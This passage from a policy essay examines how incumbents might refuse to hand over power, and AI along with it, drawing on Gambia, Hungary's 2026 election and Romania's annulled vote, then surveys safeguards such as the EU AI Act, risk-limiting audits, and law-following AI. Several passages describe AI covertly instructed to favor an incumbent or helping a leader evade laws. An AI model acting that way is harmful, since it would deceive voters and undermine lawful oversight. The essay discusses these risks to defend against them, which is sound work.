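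He may also have changed his mind because he feared prosecution. On December 7, two days before the reversal, Fatoumata Jallow-Tambajang, a leader of Barrow's coalition, promised to prosecute him. According to The Irish Times' *Former Gambian ruler to be prosecuted for crimes*, she said this would happen within a year of the handover, that he would get no immunity and that the coalition would not let him leave the country. Hartmann writes that many observers thought this threat led to the reversal. The timing is consistent with that, but also with the corrected count being the cause. Both may have contributed, since the narrower margin gave him an excuse to stay and the threat made leaving office much worse for him.

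The coalition then tried to make it safer for Jammeh to leave office. Its spokesman, Halifa Sallah, said later in December that Jammeh would not face prosecution, according to *Gambia's Jammeh does not face prosecution on leaving office*. Jammeh had little reason to believe this, because the coalition could change its mind again once it controlled the police.

Jammeh still had the army. Soldiers occupied the electoral commission's offices on December 13, and the army chief reaffirmed his loyalty to Jammeh on January 4, according to the German broadcaster DW. Barrow fled to Senegal and took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy there on January 19. That day, troops sent by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, entered The Gambia. The army chief switched his allegiance to Barrow. Jammeh left on January 21 for Equatorial Guinea, where he would face no prosecution, and took belongings worth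 $11.4 million, including a fleet of luxury cars.

In the formula's terms, the invasion sharply reduced his chance of success, and the exile deal made leaving worth more. The deal also let him escape justice, at least for a time. Hartmann thinks a peaceful departure would have been very unlikely without the deal.

The same pressure would be much harder to apply to a country with the most advanced AI. Hartmann attributes its success in The Gambia to ECOWAS's legal authority to intervene, the country's small army, Jammeh's lack of allies and the determination of Nigeria and Senegal. He doubts it would work elsewhere in Africa. The United States and China lead in AI and have two of the world's strongest armies, so no neighbor could send troops to enforce an election result.

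### A concession in Hungary, April 2026

Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for 16 years when he faced Péter Magyar's Tisza party on April 12, 2026. Election monitors from the OSCE, a European security organization, concluded in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that voters had a genuine choice but that the ruling party had systemic advantages. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, gives details in a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly:

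- Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies had used two-thirds majorities in parliament to change the constitution and fill the top posts in the courts, the prosecution service and the media regulator.
- The government and Fidesz together received about 65% of the airtime in the main public channel's news, mostly neutral or positive. Tisza received about 29%, mostly negative.
- Parliament had abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025, and state-funded mailings and billboards repeated Fidesz's messages.
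- Anonymous accounts spread AI-generated videos that attacked the opposition.

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 36.7% of the vote and lost to Tisza, which won 55.3%, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by a group that campaigns against authoritarian governments. Orbán conceded on election night and promised to "serve the Hungarian nation and our homeland from opposition", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) confirmed in *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* that power changed hands peacefully.

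*Breaking the Spell* also calls Orbán's use of AI a "flop". The group clearly favored his defeat and did not measure how many votes the AI videos changed, but the videos were not enough to keep him in power. Fidesz was also not the only party with access to this kind of AI, and Magyar turned some of the videos into jokes at Fidesz's expense.

Several conditions for refusal were missing. Orbán had reason to think he could return, because he had lost office in 2002 and won it back in 2010. He also remained leader of his party. Days after the defeat, he said Fidesz needed a "complete renewal", which led to speculation about his future as leader, according to PBS's *Hungary's Orbán calls for his party's renewal after stunning election defeat* (2026). The party re-elected him on June 13, although some former loyalists had pressed him to leave politics, according to Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon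 sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026).

Leaving office carried some risk for him. Magyar had campaigned on ending corruption, and the new government set up an agency to recover assets and began corruption investigations. So fear of exposure doesn't always lead an incumbent to refuse to leave.

The size of Orbán's defeat limits what the case can prove. He lost by almost 19 points with turnout of nearly 80%, so a refusal to leave would have had little chance of success. Jammeh lost by less than 4 points, and nobody knows how either man would have responded to the other's margin. Hungary also had more experience with handovers. Its governments had lost four elections since 1990 and left each time, while no Gambian government had ever lost an election and left. Przeworski found that first handovers are rare partly because incumbents who lose often don't leave.

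### Colleagues, soldiers and courts

An incumbent's colleagues may have much more to gain from accepting the result than she does. A 45-year-old minister, for example, can run for the top job in four years. Suppose that keeping the leader in power is worth 60 to him, leaving office is worth 50, and a failed attempt is worth -100. By the formula, he should support a refusal only if its chance of success is above about 94%. He may also worry that a leader with loyal AI will no longer need him afterward.

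Colleagues who fear punishment have less reason to break with the leader. Hartmann notes that the threats in The Gambia targeted Jammeh's closest allies as well as him, which gave them a reason to stand by him. But twelve ambassadors called on him to step down, and he fired them. A successor who promises to investigate only the people at the top would give everyone below them more reason to abandon the leader.

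Soldiers often wait to see who is winning. The Gambian army chief was loyal to Jammeh on January 4 and to Barrow about two weeks later, after foreign troops had made Jammeh's defeat likely. Each commander who leaves gives the next one a reason to follow, so an incumbent's chance of success can collapse quickly. A few officers who stall can also make a difference, as they did in South Korea in 2024. AI-controlled weapons that obeyed only the president would not switch sides in this way.

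Courts can make defeat easier to accept, because a loser who doubts the count can ask for a ruling instead of using force. Jammeh had largely destroyed this option. He asked the Supreme Court for a new election, but according to *Bye bye Jammeh*, he had sacked most of its judges 18 months earlier, so it could not hear his case before May, months after his term ended in January.

### Why a government might build limits on its own power

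Jammeh's problem illustrates the "political insurance" theory, which explains why governments create courts that can overrule them. A party that expects to lose power may want limits on whoever governs next. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg argues that politicians writing a constitution will create a stronger constitutional court the more uncertain they are about the next elections. He tested this by comparing the powers of constitutional courts in Eastern European countries with the strength of the largest party in each parliament.

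The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that limits on power will cost a government 10 if it stays in office and save it 30 if it loses. If d is its chance of losing, the limits are worth having when

d × 30 > (1 − d) × 10,

which means when its chance of losing is above 25%.

Italy's Communists and Socialists followed this logic after the Second World War. They opposed a constitutional court while the constitution was being written, arguing that it would override the people's will, but championed it once they were stuck in opposition.

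The broader evidence that leaders use courts as insurance against losing office is fairly good. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* examined 204 countries between 1781 and 2011 and found that domestic electoral politics helped explain why countries gave courts the power to strike down laws. Independent courts also seem to protect former leaders, since those who left office between 1960 and 2004 were more likely to escape punishment where courts were independent. *The Case for Independent Courts* finds that even autocrats tolerate more independent courts when their hold on power looks shaky, and suggests that they hope for protection from reprisals.

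Fear of defeat can also have the opposite effect. Popova, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*, argues that intense competition makes courts in new democracies less independent. She compares Ukraine, where incumbents around 2000 had a realistic chance of losing, with Russia, where competition was fading. *Judges and Politicians* sets out the same theory: "weak incumbents need subservient courts". A friendly judge can disqualify a rival before the vote. Przeworski similarly told Gultasli that some governments undermine democracy because they might otherwise lose.

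The two theories may apply to different situations. An independent court helps a politician after she has lost, while an obedient one helps her avoid losing. If defeat means a few years in opposition, the independent court is more useful to her. If it could mean prison, she may focus entirely on winning and prefer the obedient one. Insurance therefore works best in countries where losing is already fairly safe.

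AI could weaken a government's incentive to insure against losing. The government in the example above would accept limits on its power because it had a 40% chance of losing, but it would refuse them if exclusive access to AI cut that chance to 10%. It might also doubt that a court could restrain a successor who had the same AI. A government is therefore more likely to accept limits early, while several parties still think they could lose and nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems.

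Insurance also fails if the winner can cancel it. Fidesz had given its appointees long terms, and the elected members of the national election commission were due to serve until 2031. These terms protected the party's own appointees, whereas an independent court would protect any loser. Then the electoral system, which favors the largest party, gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. Tisza moved quickly to reshape the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media, and *Breaking the Spell* acknowledges that some of these changes were controversial. PACE welcomed the new government's first steps but warned it against "replacing one majoritarian practice with another". Rules that both parties wanted to keep might have protected Fidesz better.

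### Leaders who expect a rival to inherit what they shape

A leader who expects to hand over power may also use AI persuasion differently from one who expects to keep it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models leaders who need majority support for their policies and can pay to change public opinion. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. Circumstances can change, so a leader may need support for a policy one year and for its opposite the next.

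A leader with no rival does best when the public is split almost evenly. She can reverse a 52% majority on a policy by moving about 2 points of opinion, compared with 30 points for an 80% majority. So whenever changing opinion is worthwhile for her, she moves it toward an even split, and she gets there sooner if persuasion is cheaper.

When two opposed leaders alternate in power, either can easily win a majority from an evenly split public. The outgoing leader then has a reason to push opinion well past the halfway point, into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region, where her rival would find it hard to reverse. The public may end up more united than it would under a single leader. With alternating leaders, cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce polarization.

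A made-up example shows how AI could break such a lock. Suppose getting a policy through is worth 9 to whoever governs, and moving public opinion by x points costs x² / 100. Ignoring later elections, a leader would be willing to move opinion by up to 30 points. If 85% of the public supports the outgoing leader's policy, her rival would have to move opinion by 35 points, so he wouldn't try. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, he would be willing to move it by up to 60 points, which is enough to overturn any majority. The outgoing leader then can't protect her policies by changing minds before she leaves. She might conclude that she has to keep the AI, although leaders in Kunievsky's model can't do this because power alternates regardless of what they want.

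The model also assumes that opinions stay where leaders put them until someone spends resources to move them again. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect wore off within months. If leaders' influence on public opinion faded before the next election, it would be of little use to them, and they would have to keep spending to maintain it. The model uses "polarization" to mean only how evenly opinion is split, so people can be highly polarized in this sense without disliking each other.

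In the model, expecting a handover changes what leaders do while they are still in office, and not always for the better. A leader who knows that a rival will inherit her tools has less reason to keep the country divided, but more reason to lock in public opinion in her favor before she leaves.

### Nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies

Governments already hand over powerful tools to their rivals. American presidents have handed control of nuclear weapons to successors from the other party since 1953, and British prime ministers since 1964. The winners also inherit intelligence agencies that can read their opponents' messages. If politicians will give up these powers after losing an election, it is not obvious why they would refuse to give up AI.

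Nuclear weapons do little to help a leader stay in office. A president can't use them against a crowd outside the palace, or to collect taxes or count votes. Keeping them would add little to W for a leader whose main threat is domestic.

Intelligence agencies are a much closer comparison, and incumbents have misused them. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI watch civil rights activists at the 1964 Democratic convention. Richard Nixon, a Republican, tried to use the CIA to stop the FBI from investigating the Watergate burglary. The CIA's deputy director at first relayed the request to the FBI but soon refused to put it in writing, and the investigation went on. Both agencies depended on staff who could refuse, though they did not always do so.

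AI that obeyed completely would remove this check, as Davidson warned in his interview with Gultasli. An agency's staff also stay when the government changes, so an incumbent can't easily turn the agency into a private tool that she would lose by leaving office.

The comparison with nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies holds for much of the AI that governments use now. Several companies sell models of similar ability, opposition parties can buy them, and people still carry out most of the government's work. An incumbent who gave up such AI could rent most of what she lost. The comparison holds less well for AI that can be used against opponents at home, that rivals can't obtain, and that needs almost nobody's cooperation. Nuclear weapons can't be used against opponents at home, and both they and intelligence agencies depend on many people's cooperation.

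## How a government can protect an election from AI manipulation

A government that tries to protect an election from AI manipulation is usually also competing in it. In Hungary's 2026 campaign, the governing party, Fidesz, and its proxies used AI-generated videos more intensively than any other political actors, according to Political Capital (2026), a research institute in Budapest. Many people also told international observers that the state's messages and resources were not separate enough from the party's campaign (ODIHR, *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026, Interim Report*, 2026). If Hungarian ministers had been able to remove deceptive AI content, the party that made much of it would have decided what counted as deceptive.

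A government should test each measure by asking whether an incumbent who expects to lose could use it against her opponents. This is harder if she can't dismiss the people who make the decisions and if the rule also binds her own ministries. A power to publish facts is safer than a power to delete statements, because rivals can answer a misleading fact sheet.

### The EU's rules on AI that influences votes

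The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It classes a system as "high-risk" if someone intends it to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote, and voters see its output directly. Developers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and from draft guidelines analyzed in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026).

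| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A campaign chatbot that tries to win voters over | A general chatbot that declines to give voting advice |
| Software that targets political ads | Software that drafts slogans for a party to review |
| An app that matches voters with parties | An election authority's neutral information chatbot |
| | Software that only counts ballots |

The classification depends on intent, so it doesn't cover a social media feed that happens to sway voters. If a company secretly instructed its popular assistant to favor the incumbent, the assistant would be covered, but regulators would have to prove the company's intent. General chatbots that give voting advice are a gray area. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organizations that support democracy, reads the draft as covering chatbots without safeguards and wants this made explicit in the final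 version, due by the end of 2026.

The rules do fairly well on the incumbent test. A 2026 European Union amendment makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. The AI Office can inspect company offices, examine records and question staff, which could uncover hidden instructions. A national government can't use these powers to harass a company that displeases it. But national authorities supervise campaign chatbots that a small firm builds on another company's model, which is the kind an opposition party is likely to buy.

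The European Partnership for Democracy also wants the guidelines to exclude software that checks voters' eligibility, because its purpose is administrative. That is reasonable for software without hidden bias, but a signature checker secretly biased against opposition districts would look just as administrative, so election offices need another rule that catches it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so they will not cover France's presidential election in April 2027. Systems already on the market before the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

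Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear when a changed vote counts as significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* that the official guidelines on the ban lack concrete election examples. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to label it, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains.

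### The EU's rules on political advertising

A separate EU regulation has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It requires political ads, online and offline, to carry a label showing who paid for them, what they cost and which audience they target, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. In October 2026 the Commission opened a pilot version of a public archive of online political ads. An archive lets rivals and journalists see what a campaign told different groups of voters, though it doesn't record private conversations with a chatbot.

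Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with its rules on them. In Hungary this hurt the incumbent party, Fidesz. Political Capital found that Fidesz had dominated social media through paid ads and tried to make up for losing them by posting twice as much as its rival, Tisza. Tisza's candidates still reached two to three times as many people. Tisza won easily, so its candidates might have reached more people anyway, but the case shows that limiting paid political ads can help the opposition when the incumbent has more money.

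An incumbent can also advertise through the state, as Fidesz did with billboards and mailings. The regulation exempts official information unless a government designs it to influence an election, but a government can present its campaign messages as official information.

### American deepfake laws and free speech

Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on AI in elections. More than half the states have passed laws on political deepfakes, starting with Texas in 2019. Some of these laws ban deceptive AI content near an election, and others require it to be labeled.

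The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits these laws. In 2024 the political parodist Christopher Kohls posted a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. California then banned materially deceptive content about candidates for 120 days before an election. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label so large that it would have filled Kohls's whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025, reasoning that it restricted far too much protected speech and that people could answer false videos with true statements. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

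Minnesota has a harsher law, under which sharing a deepfake to influence an election can be a crime and a convicted candidate forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls and a state lawmaker failed to get an early order blocking it, partly because of problems with standing and timing, so their loss is weak evidence that the law is constitutional. The social media company X brought its own challenge in April 2025.

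The incumbent test supports the judge's caution in the California case, because a prosecutor who owes her job to the governor could charge the governor's opponent over a satirical video, and an acquittal after the election would come too late. Laws against lying about when, where or how to vote are much safer, because a court can check such a statement against the official rules. The Supreme Court wrote in a 2018 case that it did not doubt states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

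Older laws also cover some uses of AI. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its caller ID rules, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

### Telling voters that a persuader is AI

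A disclosure rule requires a chatbot to identify itself as AI at the start of a conversation. This prevents a campaign from passing off a chatbot as a neighbor, and it alerts rivals and journalists that the campaign is using AI. But disclosure probably doesn't make the chatbot's arguments much less persuasive. Participants in the *Nature* study of voters knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their views anyway.

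A voter also needs to know whom the AI is working for. The notice "You are talking to an AI system" doesn't distinguish a neutral assistant from one that the incumbent has secretly instructed. A better notice would name the sponsor and the purpose, for example "This is an AI system working for the Smith campaign, and it will try to win your vote." A company that wants to persuade covertly will not disclose this voluntarily, so the government needs inspectors who can read a system's instructions and test its answers over time.

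An incumbent could abuse such a rule by enforcing it only against her opponents. Publishing the number of inspections and penalties for each party would make that easier to spot.

### Proof of where media came from

One way to help people tell real media from fakes is to mark what AI makes. The EU has required this of new AI tools since August 2026 and of older ones since December 2, 2026, and more than 180 companies have signed a voluntary code on how to do it, according to Mondaq. Marks help identify AI media made by honest or careless users, but a propagandist can remove them or use an open model that doesn't add them.

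The second is to certify what a camera records. The camera computes a short code, called a hash, from the image file and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. If anyone changes even a single pixel, the file no longer matches the signed code. Editing software can add its own signed entries, so a newspaper can show that it only cropped the picture. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the whole record.

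A valid signature shows that a particular device signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since. It can't show that the scene was real, because a camera that signs its files can still film a screen showing a fake, or actors stuffing a ballot box. Signing keys and cameras also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one camera model after a photographer got it to sign an image taken by a different camera.

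Certification could also help a cheating incumbent. A poll worker who films fraud on an old phone would have no certificate for the footage, so the incumbent could call it fake. If certificates name the person who made the recording, the police could use them to find poll workers who film fraud. A valid certificate should therefore count in favor of a recording, a missing one should not count against it, and people should be able to sign recordings anonymously.

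### Paper ballots and audits

Paper ballots protect the count from both hacking and false claims of hacking. Officials can check the winner without recounting every ballot by using a risk-limiting audit, a method developed by the statistician Philip Stark. They draw paper ballots at random until the sample strongly supports the announced winner. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the announced winner lost. With a limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

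The number of ballots needed depends on the winner's lead, m, as a share of the votes, and on the risk limit, r. If auditors only look at the paper, a correct result takes on average about

2 × ln(1/r) / m² ballots.

If they can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of the same ballot, and find no errors, they need about 2.1 × ln(1/r) / m. With a 5% limit, this gives:

| Winner's lead | Paper only | Paper compared with machine records |
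|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 310 |
| 0.2% | 1.5 million | 3,100 |

The last row matches the earlier example of an incumbent who loses a state by 4,000 votes out of two million. Officials with only paper ballots might as well count every one, but if they also had matching records, a few teams could finish the check in days, while the fake video of the ballot scanner was still spreading.

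An audit confirms who won according to the ballots in the boxes. It can't show that only eligible people cast them, that nobody swapped the boxes or that voters made up their own minds. It also won't convince everyone, as some people still rejected Georgia's 2020 presidential result after a hand count confirmed it.

An audit is hard to turn against the opposition because both parties can watch every step. In Colorado, which ran the first regular statewide audits of this kind in 2017, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to help pick the ballots, so nobody can choose a sample that suits them. Seals, cameras and a log of everyone who handles the ballots before the audit matter as much as the statistics.

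### Fast corrections and contacts at AI companies

Election officials can answer a false claim much faster than a court or an audit can. They can also prepare answers in advance, because most fraud stories repeat old themes. Before the election, an office could publish a page explaining why scanning a ballot twice would show up in the totals. If a fake video of double scanning then appeared, chatbots that search the web could find the page as well as the video.

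Officials should publish evidence along with their denials, because governments can issue false denials too. In 2024, Venezuela's authorities called the opposition's genuine tally sheets forgeries. If a correction links to the voter sign-in totals, readers can check it themselves without having to trust whoever issued it.

If a chatbot gives the wrong election date, officials need to reach someone who can fix it. Bode and Groome report that Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst, described a sizable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, advised states and local governments to make their own rules because there is no federal law. Each company could name a contact who must respond within hours during voting.

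Such a channel would be dangerous if an incumbent could use it to have criticism removed. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case in which two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to delete posts. It ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide how much pressure officials may put on platforms. A safe channel would accept only corrections about voting procedures, publish every request and be open to all parties.

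### Romania annuls a presidential vote

Romania did much more than correct false claims. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly came first in the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, according to JURIST's *Romania prosecutors launch criminal case against former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu* (2025).

The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, the government declassified intelligence reports. According to BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024), the reports alleged an undeclared €1 million campaign that used 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

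The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, summarizes the court's reasoning in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The court found that campaigners had manipulated voters and denied the candidates equal opportunity by using digital technology and AI without transparency, and that undeclared money had paid for campaigning. Nobody alleged that officials had miscounted the votes.

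The ruling kept President Klaus Iohannis in office after his term was due to end. He resigned in February 2025, as parliament prepared to vote on suspending him. In March the election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban.

George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round on May 4. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the runoff two weeks later by 53.6% to 46.4%. Simion conceded, then tried to use the earlier annulment as a precedent, asking the court to annul this election too and citing foreign interference. The court unanimously refused, and Dan took office peacefully.

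### What investigators found about AI

In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, accused Russia of a large campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. According to SpotMedia, he described more than 20,000 TikTok bots, created in 2022 and 2023 with email addresses registered in Russia and activated a day before the vote. Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial* reports that he said much of the online promotion was AI-generated. The Institute for the Study of War reported that TikTok linked one network aimed at Romanian and Moldovan users to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

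These findings strengthen the case that someone secretly promoted Georgescu, but they are much weaker evidence that AI decided the vote. A bot doesn't need generative AI to like and repost videos, and the findings describe how the campaign worked without measuring how many votes it won. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) gives Romania as an example of a Russian operation that used AI and other digital tools. It says the operation "reportedly influenced" the result, which is about as strong a wording as the evidence allows.

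Prosecutors also sent Georgescu and 21 others to trial over an alleged coup plot, according to Brussels Signal's *Georgescu denies coup accusations and says prosecutor using justice like a bullet* (2025). Georgescu denies wrongdoing. The alleged plot was a response to the annulment, so even a conviction would not show that the first round was unfair.

### The objections to the annulment

Critics argued that the court acted on too little evidence. In Brussels Signal's *Council of Europe legal body casts doubt Romanian election annulment* (2025), Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, said the declassified documents gave no concrete evidence of Russian interference. The stronger findings came nine months later, too late to justify the court's ruling.

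Some of the promotion may also have come from one of Romania's own governing parties. In December 2024 the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said someone had altered its campaign.

Others objected to the procedure, because the court reversed its own decision after four days and did so on its own initiative. The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH argued in *Venice Commission* that the annulment broke several democratic standards. It relied on a Venice Commission report that sets out general standards but expressly declines to judge the Romanian decision. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal, but this doesn't vindicate the annulment, because that court has not applied the right to free elections to presidential votes.

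The best defense of the ruling is that campaign finance laws are useless if a candidate can break them, win and still take office. The Venice Commission accepts this in principle and says that extreme violations may require annulment. Simion's 41% in the rerun suggests that TikTok did not create the far right's support, but anger about the annulment may have added to that support, so the result doesn't settle the argument.

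### What an annulment should require

Countries set different standards of proof. Some, including Norway and Romania, require a court to find that irregularities probably changed the result, while in others, including Estonia and South Korea, a possible effect is enough. The Venice Commission takes a middle position. It considers proof of a changed result too strict a requirement, but calls for "genuine and objective doubts" about the result.

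Such a standard is easier to apply to ballots than to persuasion. In 2016 Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff after finding that officials had mishandled postal votes. The irregularities affected about 78,000 votes and the winner's lead was about 31,000, so they could have changed the result. The court did not need evidence of fraud. The same candidate won the rerun.

In Romania, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. He would have missed the runoff without the illegal promotion only if it accounted for a large part of that lead. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a tiny effect could have changed who faced him. If any possible effect on the result were enough to justify annulment, a court could annul almost any close election in which somebody ran bots.

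An incumbent who expected to lose could exploit a loose standard. She could secretly pay for bots that promote her rival, claim to discover them after the vote and ask a friendly court to annul her defeat. AI would make the bots cheap. The Snoop report shows that investigators can't assume that the candidate who benefits is responsible, though it doesn't show that anyone tried such a scheme in Romania.

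The Venice Commission's standards and the incumbent test together suggest five conditions for annulling an election over online manipulation:

1. **A specific illegal act.** The court names the law that someone broke, such as a spending rule. Persuasive or misleading campaign messages are not enough.
2. **Evidence the parties can contest.** Secret intelligence may provide context, but the decision can't rest on it alone, and the candidates get a hearing.
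3. **A reasoned estimate of the effect.** The court compares the votes that the illegal act could plausibly have changed with the margin that matters.
4. **No smaller remedy.** Fines, prosecution or a new vote in one district would not repair the damage.
5. **No reward for the incumbent.** A neutral caretaker governs until a prompt rerun, so that nobody gains time in office by causing an annulment.

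The Commission does not require the fifth condition. It allows the old officeholder to stay on, and allows a replacement only if the constitution clearly provides for one. A country that wants a caretaker would therefore have to put the rule in its constitution in advance. In the Romanian case, the undeclared money was plausibly an illegal act, but the ruling did not meet the conditions on contestable evidence and on estimating the act's effect.

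### Restricting persuasive AI or sharing it

A government could limit how campaigns use persuasive AI, or make sure that all of them can use it. The best argument for limits is that equal access could still leave voters believing more falsehoods. Two rival chatbots' effects on the vote may cancel out, but each could make a few false claims in every conversation. Nobody else can answer claims made in a private conversation. A campaign that doesn't want to use AI would also have to use it to keep up.

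However, restrictions become harder to enforce as AI spreads. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Foreign governments could then ignore a ban that law-abiding parties would follow. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that societies also prepare for AI they can't restrict, through measures like provenance checks and transparent investigations.

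Restrictions can also give the incumbent an unfair advantage. If a regulator bans "manipulative" chatbots, somebody has to decide whether the opposition's chatbot is manipulative, and the incumbent might call her own a public information service to avoid the ban.

The best argument for equal access is that it needs no such judge. It also gives losing parties more reason to accept defeat, because they can use the same AI next time. The Venice Commission calls for parties to have minimum access to AI tools for managing their campaigns, and for independent audits to check that platforms' algorithms don't favor one side. Equal access would require a company that sold a model to one campaign to offer it to every registered party on the same day, at the same price and with the same limits.

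But access to the same AI doesn't make parties equally powerful, because a governing party may also have more money, a large voter database and friendly television channels. A state-run AI service for all parties would let the incumbent read opponents' plans or have the AI give them slightly worse advice. Parties should therefore be able to choose among independent suppliers and keep their data out of the government's reach.

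For persuasion of the strength that researchers have measured, equal access is a better general rule than a ban, because several companies sell similar models and a ban would give an incumbent more power than the chatbots would. Restrictions make sense for specific conduct that rivals can't answer or match, such as hiding an assistant's sponsor or sending voters a false election date. If one AI system were so much stronger than its competitors that whoever used it would almost certainly win, banning its use in campaigns would be safer than sharing it, provided the ban also covered the government. Neither equal access nor a ban would work against a system that the incumbent has kept secret, because rivals can't ask for it and regulators don't know to look for it.

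## How a government can bind itself to hand over its AI

Suppose a president promises in May to keep the government's AI out of her campaign and to hand all of it to whoever wins. If she loses in November, breaking the promise might let her stay in office. Her rivals can foresee this in May, so they have little reason to believe her, even though she may mean it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A person would gain from making a believable promise but can't make one, because everyone knows she will later want to break it.

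A leader's promise to hand over the government's AI becomes believable if she can't easily undo it alone. A directive she signed gives little protection, because she can cancel it with another signature. A statute is stronger because the legislature has to vote to repeal it. It also helps if removing a limit takes a long time. If it takes six months, an American president who starts after losing in November won't finish before her term ends in January.

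Some current limits on government AI fail this test. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the department could rescind it at any time. An executive order requires the government's AI to seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral. Forethought likes these requirements but wants Congress to make them law.

The limits also have to bind the successor. In the earlier example, an incumbent who fears how her successor will use AI is better off refusing to leave if her chance of success is above 37%. Suppose that limits on AI cut the value of keeping power from 200 to 120. If they bind only her, the threshold rises to 50%. If they also bind her successor, she has less to fear, so leaving might be worth 40 instead of 10, and the threshold rises to 64%.

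### A ban on partisan use

Forethought recommended in 2025 that governments ban partisan use of their AI. In the United States, the Hatch Act of 1939 similarly bars most federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election, but it exempts the president and vice president. A ban on partisan AI use would have to cover the president's orders.

Under such a ban, a benefits agency's chatbot could explain a new child payment but couldn't warn parents that the opposition would abolish it. Ordinary government work is harder to separate from campaigning, because ministers have to defend their policies and popular policies win votes. A workable law would therefore name forbidden tasks, such as targeting swing voters or researching the government's opponents. Enforcing it would still depend on someone outside the executive finding out about violations.

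### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, including government, should serve their superiors only within the law. The paper defines "agents" as systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. These agents would refuse orders that violate a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

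O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. They argue that AI models can already read laws and reason about them, so programmers don't need to translate a few statutes into code, as they would have under older proposals.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government gives AI agents public power, it should check that they obey the law even when ordered to break it. For instance, examiners could put an agent in a simulated election office and order it in a hundred different ways to delete valid voter registrations. If the agent passed, they could record a hash of its model so that inspectors could later check whether the real office was still using the same one.

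Law-following AI could also make other promises more believable. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI that will break the law makes it harder for anyone to commit to what they will do with much more advanced AI. Its example is two countries that want to agree not to race to build such AI. Similarly, a law requiring a defeated president to hand over her AI restrains her less if the AI will help her evade it.

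Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting obedience to the law into AI. Forethought lists other open questions, such as which laws an agent should follow and how it should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. A more modest rule would require AI only to refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. Forethought concedes that this would also be hard to assess, but the rule would cover the acts that matter most after an election, such as falsifying the result or arresting the winner.

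### Logs, alerts and whistleblowers

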